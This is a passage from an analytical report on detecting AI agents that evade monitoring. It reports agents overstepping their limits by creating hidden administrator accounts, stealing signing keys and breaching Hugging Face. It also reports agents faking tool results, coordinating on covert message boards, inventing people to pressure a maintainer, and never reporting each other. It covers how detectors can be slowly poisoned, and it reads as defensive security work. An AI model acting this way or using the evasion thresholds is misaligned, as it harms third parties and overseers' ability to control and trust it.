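$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-m_0-d)$$

The sum $S_t$ starts at zero, and the test raises an alert when it reaches a limit $h$. With $d=3$ and $h=20$, an account that makes five extra connections every day triggers an alert on the tenth day, and one that makes eight extra connections every day triggers it on the fourth. An account that drifts as fast as the original detector allows makes 30, 31 and 32 connections on the first three days. The sum is then 7, 15 and 24 on those days, so the alert comes on the third day.

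An account avoids an alert only while its total excess over $T$ days stays below $dT+h$. Over 30 days that limit is 110 connections, compared with 735 for an account that increases its activity as the self-updating baseline rises. The test does not catch a steady excess of three connections a day or less, and $d$ or $h$ would have to be larger to allow for a real account's ordinary variation.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) derived similar bounds for a detector that flags anything more than a fixed radius from the average of past activity. If the detector remembers everything, each new record moves the average less than the one before. Moving an average of 1,000 records by three radii then takes about 19,000 malicious records, compared with 3,000 if the detector keeps a fixed number of records. Remembering everything is therefore safer,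 but the detector then adapts poorly when legitimate work changes.

The attacker's share of the data matters more. If an attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the records and harmless records keep arriving, the expected shift never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\ \text{radii}$$

regardless of how long the attacker continues. Kloft and Laskov calculated that, for 20 kinds of attack on real web traffic, an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. They then simulated the hardest case, and the attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 per cent.

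This limit does not protect a baseline built only from an agent's own history, because the agent supplies all the data. In a baseline shared by 40 equally active agents, one agent supplies 2.5 per cent of the data and can shift the average by only about 0.03 radii. If 20 of them drift in the same direction, the limit rises to a full radius. Copies of one model could drift together without coordinating.

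Kloft and Laskov also recommend watching the false-positive rate. As a baseline moves towards an attack, some harmless activity falls outside it and raises alerts. When the rate passes a set limit, the defender reloads an earlier, safe baseline and stops updating it for a time. Analysts who respond to the extra alerts by relaxing the cut-off would help the attacker.

These tests are all poor at detecting the creation of a single new key, because creating one may not change any average. They are more useful for detecting later use of the key.

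### Spreading activity over time or identities

An agent's activity may be too small to flag on any one day or under any one account. *ProvAgent*, for example, investigates each day separately and can break a long attack into fragments. It also fits events to a standard order of attack stages, which can fail when an intrusion begins with persistence. An agent is likely to begin there because it has legitimate access from the start.

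Defenders can detect misbehaviour spread thinly across many agents by adding up activity at more than one level. Suppose each of 40 agents makes three more connections than usual, and the standard deviation for one agent is about six. Each agent is only 0.5 standard deviations above its average. If the agents normally vary independently, their combined excess of 120 connections is 3.2 standard deviations above the group's average, which is high enough to investigate. Pooling can also hide a single agent's misbehaviour, so a defender needs to score each agent, the group, and each shared object, such as an account to which several agents have each added a permission.

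Spreading work out also has drawbacks for the agents. If each of 50 runs has an independent 2 per cent chance of raising an alert, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Smaller steps lower the chance of an alert in each run but require more runs or more time. The runs also have to pass information to one another, and those messages can leave more traces.

Short-lived credentials make it harder for an agent to wait before acting. If it plans to finish next month, it needs a means of access that will still work then, and defenders can find that access in the meantime by taking an inventory.

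### Corrupting the records

All of these defences assume the records are accurate. Kloft and Laskov assume that an attacker can add data but cannot change what is already there, and Ferrel's insider could not rewrite the logs. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that stores its logs may be able to change existing data and rewrite the logs. METR found altered transcripts in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. An agent can also leave existing log entries intact but add text that misleads a language model triaging alerts.

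Log integrity requires that the monitored party be unable to change its own record. Each machine should send its log entries immediately to a separate store that accepts new entries but does not allow edits or deletions. The store needs its own administrators, and no agent should hold their credentials, even one that maintains the logging software.

A hash chain reveals changes to the store itself. Each entry's fingerprint depends on its contents and on the previous fingerprint:

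$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,\text{entry}_i)$$

In a hash-chained log, each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous one, so deleting or editing an entry makes every later fingerprint stop matching. An intruder who controls the log store could recalculate the whole chain, so the defender regularly copies the latest fingerprint to another system for comparison.

A chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. To detect gaps in logging, defenders need each logging program to send regular signals that it is still running, and an alert when those signals stop. They also need independent sensors. If two detectors each miss 30 per cent of cases and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 9 per cent. If they read the same log, one deleted entry can make both miss the case. In the ROME case, the team needed both firewall and training records to identify the agent.

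### Decoys and forbidden objects

Decoy credentials can expose an agent whose other activity looks ordinary. Alerting when a decoy is used will usually produce fewer false alarms than alerting when it is read, since backup programs and security scanners read many files.

Maestre Vidal and Sotelo Monge note that researchers typically assume malicious employees already know the organisation's systems, and so rely mainly on decoys and deterrence to counter them rather than on behavioural analytics. Decoys are easier to apply to AI agents than deterrence is, because agents have no job or freedom to lose. If five of the 20 credentials that an agent can find are decoys and it tries four at random, it has a 72 per cent chance of using at least one decoy. If it suspects that some are decoys, it has to avoid real credentials too.

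Decoys work only against an agent that goes looking for access. An agent that uses its own permissions to create an account, or that can read the list of decoys, won't touch one. CERT's simulated logs include decoy files, so researchers could compare how well decoys and anomaly scores detect the same insiders.

Rules against particular objects cover some of the cases that decoys miss. A rule that no agent may create an administrator account doesn't depend on a baseline, so gradual drift can't weaken it. The rule should describe the result rather than one way of reaching it. Wagner and Soto consider it trivial to evade detectors that look for the signature of a known attack, because an attacker only has to vary the attack slightly. An unapproved account appears in the inventory however the agent created it.

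### The cost of blending in

A capable agent may be able to disguise any action as normal work. The strongest evidence is that Goyal and colleagues did not have to change their attacks to hide them. The normal behavior of general-purpose coding agents also varies widely, which gives them plenty of room to hide. Wagner and Soto's search program took only a few hours to find a disguise.

The main argument that evasion is limited is that an agent that has to look normal can do only what normal agents do. Wagner and Soto's experiment partly supports this. Three actions in the original attack never occurred in the program's normal activity, so any version that used them would be detected. The researchers had to replace an interactive session on the machine with a fixed set of actions. But one of those actions added a hidden administrator account, so the restriction did not prevent covert persistence.

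The need to blend in therefore seems to limit how much harm an agent can do, and how quickly, more than it limits persistence. An agent copying a large database must either do something conspicuous or take a long time. Creating one account takes a moment, and it is routine in a role that creates accounts every day. An agent with a narrow job and few permissions is much more restricted, because creating any account would be unusual for it.

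An agent trying to keep running somewhere else also needs access to a model, which limits its ability to evade detection. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look for such agents is network traffic to model providers. This traffic reveals less at a company whose agents call models all day, and a leftover account or simple script produces none.

Bollinger and colleagues also point out that as an agent proves useful, people review its work less critically and lose track of what it has done. An agent that everyone trusts may not need to hide its actions, so reviewers should check new accounts, keys and scheduled jobs just as strictly when an agent has a good record.

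### What agents know about their monitors

Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker knows how the detector works and roughly what it has learned, as do Kloft and Laskov. Human insiders can learn some of this over years at a company, from colleagues, security training and seeing which actions prompt a call from the security team.

An agent can learn about monitors from its training data, which probably includes public research on detectors and the source code of some of them. A coding agent may also be able to read the company's own monitoring rules if they are in a repository where it works. But an agent usually lacks an employee's experience with the monitors, because most runs start without any memory of earlier ones and it seldom finds out whether it raised an alert. Shared notes can fill this gap if one agent records what happened and others read it.

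Training could also unintentionally teach a model what a monitor misses. If developers penalise the model whenever a monitor raises an alert, they reward both good behaviour and misbehaviour that the monitor fails to detect. Keeping at least one monitor out of training gives them an independent check.

Agents may also be worse than people at concealing what they know. Ferrel turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning partly because, in early trials, the insider had described its plan for avoiding attention instead of carrying it out. This was a small model playing the role of an insider, and stronger models may reveal less. Still, the early trials give a good reason to monitor what agents write as well as what they do.

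Defenders should plan for an agent that knows the general detection method, but they can still hide the details from it. Wagner and Soto did not measure how accurately an attacker could predict a particular machine's baseline, or whether differences between machines would make this harder. Storing cut-offs, baselines and decoy lists where agents cannot read them takes little effort and forces an agent to guess them.

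## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of detection

An OpenAI agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May 2026, and the agents' last known message board was removed 69 days later, on 20 July. OpenAI staff saw some of this activity after about two weeks. The company has published dates for most of the events, often with times to the minute (in UTC). These dates show how much of the delay came from poor detection and how much from how people handled the signals they had.

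### The first message board

The earliest known misuse of Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, dates from 20 April, when an agent saved an arbitrary file there. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential they used to fetch packages also let them write files, so they did not have to exploit a flaw.

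By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. Some of the information they used to find it came from the message board. At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand what either observation meant for containment.

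On 26 June, agents used another flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. They created administrator accounts at 20:28 and 20:37, and later that night added a plug-in that could run commands. Both accounts met the definition of covert persistence.

The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many of a network's entry points to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation the agents were taking, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 29 June, agents ran a plug-in for the first time, which let them execute commands on Artifactory itself.

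Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory fail. While restoring it the next day, responders found the plug-ins and one of the unauthorised accounts, and took the store offline. They revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt store online at 01:16 on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know about.

### The second message board

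OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, and posted on a new message board at 16:01 that day. The rebuild had removed the accounts and plug-ins, but deleting these would not remove any habit the model had learned. The main model had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised communication.

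On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous access tokens for Artifactory that were valid for a year. They failed to gain administrator rights with them, but the tokens would have let a later agent back into Artifactory.

At 04:38 on 11 July, the agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems through one of the company's servers. Over the next two days, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network, which gave them another way in. On the compromised servers, they installed a script that fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A test for regular call-backs might have caught the script, but a list of suspicious destinations would probably have missed it.

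Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted anomaly detection with first revealing the attack. The company cut off the agents on 13 July, less than three days after the first leak. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack began on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. That may be chance, but agents work through weekends, when security teams are often smaller.

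Detection does not explain all of the drop in the agents' activity. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, but the researchers could not determine why.

On 13 July, agents also stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens and issued themselves administrator credentials. OpenAI reports no alert about the second board or these credentials until 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests connected to Artifactory.

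The agents continued operating after the alert. At 14:43 they read 956 secrets from a cloud service, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. At 15:59 they took control of a machine that hosted Artifactory, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By then some of the containers and disks that agents had created were gone. A scan that evening could not have found them, though control-plane logs should have recorded their creation.

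Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Agents apparently first gained administrator rights over the rebuilt store on 13 July, so the accounts were probably no more than a week old. Finding every running copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads for the main model's family were shut down, but another version turned up and was in use until 29 July.

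### Which methods could have raised an alert

The 69 days span two boards, with a three-day gap between them. The first lasted 54 days, until OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, and the second lasted 12. The table shows how long each activity went on before that shutdown or before OpenAI blocked agents' access to the store on 20 July.

| Date | What agents did | Method that could have flagged it | Days until containment |
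|---|---|---|---:|
| 20 April | Saved a first file in Artifactory | Writer-reader graph | 76 |
| 12 May | Left the first message | Writer-reader graph | 54 |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Rule on new destinations | 40 |
| 26 June | Created two administrator accounts | Configuration comparison | 9 |
| 8 July | Started a second message board | Writer-reader graph | 12 |
| 9 July | Obtained tokens valid for a year | Configuration comparison | 11 |
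| 13 July | Issued themselves administrator credentials | Baseline of identity activity | 7 |

The third column is a judgement made with hindsight, and it is easier to choose a detector for an attack after reading a description of it. Nobody has published how many false positives these methods would have produced in the same weeks.

The case for a graph of who wrote and who read each object is still strong, because the graph could have flagged the first file 22 days before the first message. OpenAI describes the shared credentials as "reader" credentials, which suggests that agents had little legitimate reason to write anything. Writes to the second board would have been harder to attribute, because agents could make them without logging in. The graph would have needed each container's network address to distinguish one agent from another.

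The signal was also strong. Within three hours of the first message on the main July board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues received a copy of about 1.2 million messages and pieces of files from this part of the store. The same part held another 18.8 million entries, and on an initial inspection fewer than 5 per cent of these looked like ordinary use. A daily count of entries that matched no known package would probably have been enough to detect the activity.

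Comparing the store's administrators with an approved list would have revealed the two new accounts by 27 June, but not the credentials of 13 July, which the agents signed themselves without creating a new account. Half an hour after making those credentials, the agents used them to query eight administrator-only functions. A baseline of identity activity might have caught this, as might comparing the credentials in use with the store's record of those it had issued. Broadly similar monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI does not say whether the tool covered Artifactory's own administrator functions.

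Baselines for the agents themselves would have worked less well. ExploitGym tasks require agents to break into software, so attack tools and port sweeps can be a normal part of the work, which gives an analyst an innocent explanation for them. Comparison with peers could also have misled analysts. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. An agent that refused would have looked anomalous within that group, although the whole group would have stood out from the many thousands of agents that never used the board.

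### Noticing, connecting and stopping

About 14 of the 69 days passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the message board, and better detectors could have shortened that delay. The other 55 or so days passed mostly because OpenAI failed to act on what some staff already knew. Detection appears to have failed again between 8 and 19 July, when nobody noticed the new board. OpenAI had found administrator-level intruders in the same store only days earlier.

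Different people held different parts of the evidence. The team in late May had seen the message board and the internet access. The responders on 27 June knew about the board and the route into the network. On 5 July, responders found the rogue account and the plug-ins, but their leaders did not know that agents had been coordinating. If they had known, they might have asked whether agents could also communicate through the rebuilt store.

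A running risk score would not have reliably linked these signals. With a 14-day half-life, a signal from 26 May would have kept only about a fifth of its weight by 27 June. A written case file on Artifactory, open to every team that investigated it, would have kept the whole record.

Each company also held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced. Its own investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory store.

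A detector had worked, and responders had traced its alert to the right evaluation and found the message board within it. But on 27 June the on-call staff failed to escalate the alert and let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why. The staff may have treated the alert as explained once they knew that an evaluation had caused it. The evaluation was the source of the activity, but nobody had authorised agents to use a package store as a message board or a route through the network. Listing the store's administrators at that point would have exposed two accounts less than two days old.

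Stopping the run then would probably have prevented the agents from using their plug-ins two days later. It might not have prevented the July attack, since agents quickly rebuilt their access after the clean-up on 5 July. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response. It accepted slightly more blame in a blog post from the same day, writing that they "should have".

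### What METR and Redwood examined

OpenAI is the only source for most of what is known about these decisions. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so they did not examine how the first board started in May or what happened on 19 July. Nearly all of their transcripts began on or after 7 July.

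Their main finding is the scale of the second board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also enforced some rules among themselves, using words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to control shared work. At least 19 published keys for signing messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

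None of the agents told a person about other agents' misconduct. A search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered doing so, but none of those tried. Some agents refused to join the attack, but their refusals gave defenders no warning they could have used.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company did not pay them, but gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly, and they could not question the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

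To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI copied the message records on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the systems that stored them. The investigators found no successful deletion or editing of messages, but could not rule it out.

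Agents had faked tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Almost all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so this is not a rate for OpenAI's agents in general. In one test, a command appeared to return a different word from the one it should have printed. The transcript still showed the agent's earlier preparations for faking the result.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering with tool records it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found faked results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them and that they took to be the true record. OpenAI may have been describing different attempts or a different set of logs. Until this is settled, an investigator should check an agent's tool results against independent records.

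### The monitor that was not running

Before the incident, OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered many agents in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations involved in the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that even agents that were faking their tool results showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while studying this incident, so a test on the same incident is likely to overstate how well they work. OpenAI has also published no false-positive rate, which matters when it launches tens of thousands of agents at once, as it did in July.

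Staff would also have had to act on the alert. A warning one day before the breach would have come on 10 July, 13 days after on-call staff saw the message board and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's new rules on who must act may therefore matter more than the monitor. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. For the most severe alerts, responders are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The total is about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

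This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The reverse seems to have happened on 27 June. The rule will sometimes stop harmless work, but that is acceptable for an evaluation because no customer depends on it and staff can usually run it again.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in its more capable Astra class, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the machines that run agents, and automated tests of whether its detectors still work. Another project will let responders stop every run of a given evaluation or type of agent at once. If nobody answers a page, software will eventually stop evaluations automatically.

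The new escalation rules list unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to alert more senior staff. They also specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. If these rules had existed in May, the internal team's observation would have qualified for escalation without anyone guessing how serious it was.

Another of OpenAI's controls reviews an agent's riskier tool calls before they take effect. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It could have prevented some of the persistence, which a monitor that reads finished sessions could only have found later. OpenAI used it in its coding product but not in these evaluations.

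### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident less than two weeks after OpenAI's alert. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise given to seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

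AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code and edited its earlier posts when someone challenged it, but the maintainer refused.

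AISI's security team noticed the agent's activity on the morning of 28 July, when general network monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions at GitHub, which hosted the project. This worked, but it made the traffic conspicuous to AISI because Tor was an unusual destination for traffic from its machines.

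Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. That was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, although AISI had far fewer agents to stop. Detection was slower, since the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that it was not monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

The alert exposed only part of the problem, but it was enough of a lead for AISI to find the rest by automatically scanning the transcripts of all 122 runs and having experts read them.

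One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise. It also left accounts there with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used the accounts. This was covert persistence on another organisation's system, where AISI could not compare accounts with an approved list. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left. An organisation can detect the creation of such accounts only in the agent's tool calls or in its own outgoing traffic.

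AISI is now building monitors that can block actions during a run, and will require a reason for giving agents internet access. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### Incidents found months later

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, all involving test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that builds evaluations. In Anthropic's account, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models gained access to three companies' systems. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither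 Anthropic nor those companies had noticed at the time.

An alert on any outside connection from a sealed test environment might have caught all three. But an alert works only if someone is responsible for it, and here one company supplied the model while another built the environment.

The first review was also incomplete because it missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that a wider search then found a case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during an evaluation. Anthropic did not find this case until August, at least six months later. The wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

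These numbers give a rough base rate for incidents. If each incident was one run, the first review found one incident in about 47,000 runs. A monitor with 90 per cent recall that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 10,000 would have produced about 14 false alerts and found two or three of the incidents. Across 481 million transcripts, the same false-positive rate would produce about 48,000 false alerts for four known incidents. The true base rate could be higher, because the reviews may have missed some incidents.

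Analysts searching old transcripts have time to check for false alerts. The search comes too late to prevent harm, but it can still find persistence that remains in place. In January's case, an account or key left on the other organisation's system could have stayed usable for months, and a transcript might have been the only record connecting it to an AI agent.

METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.
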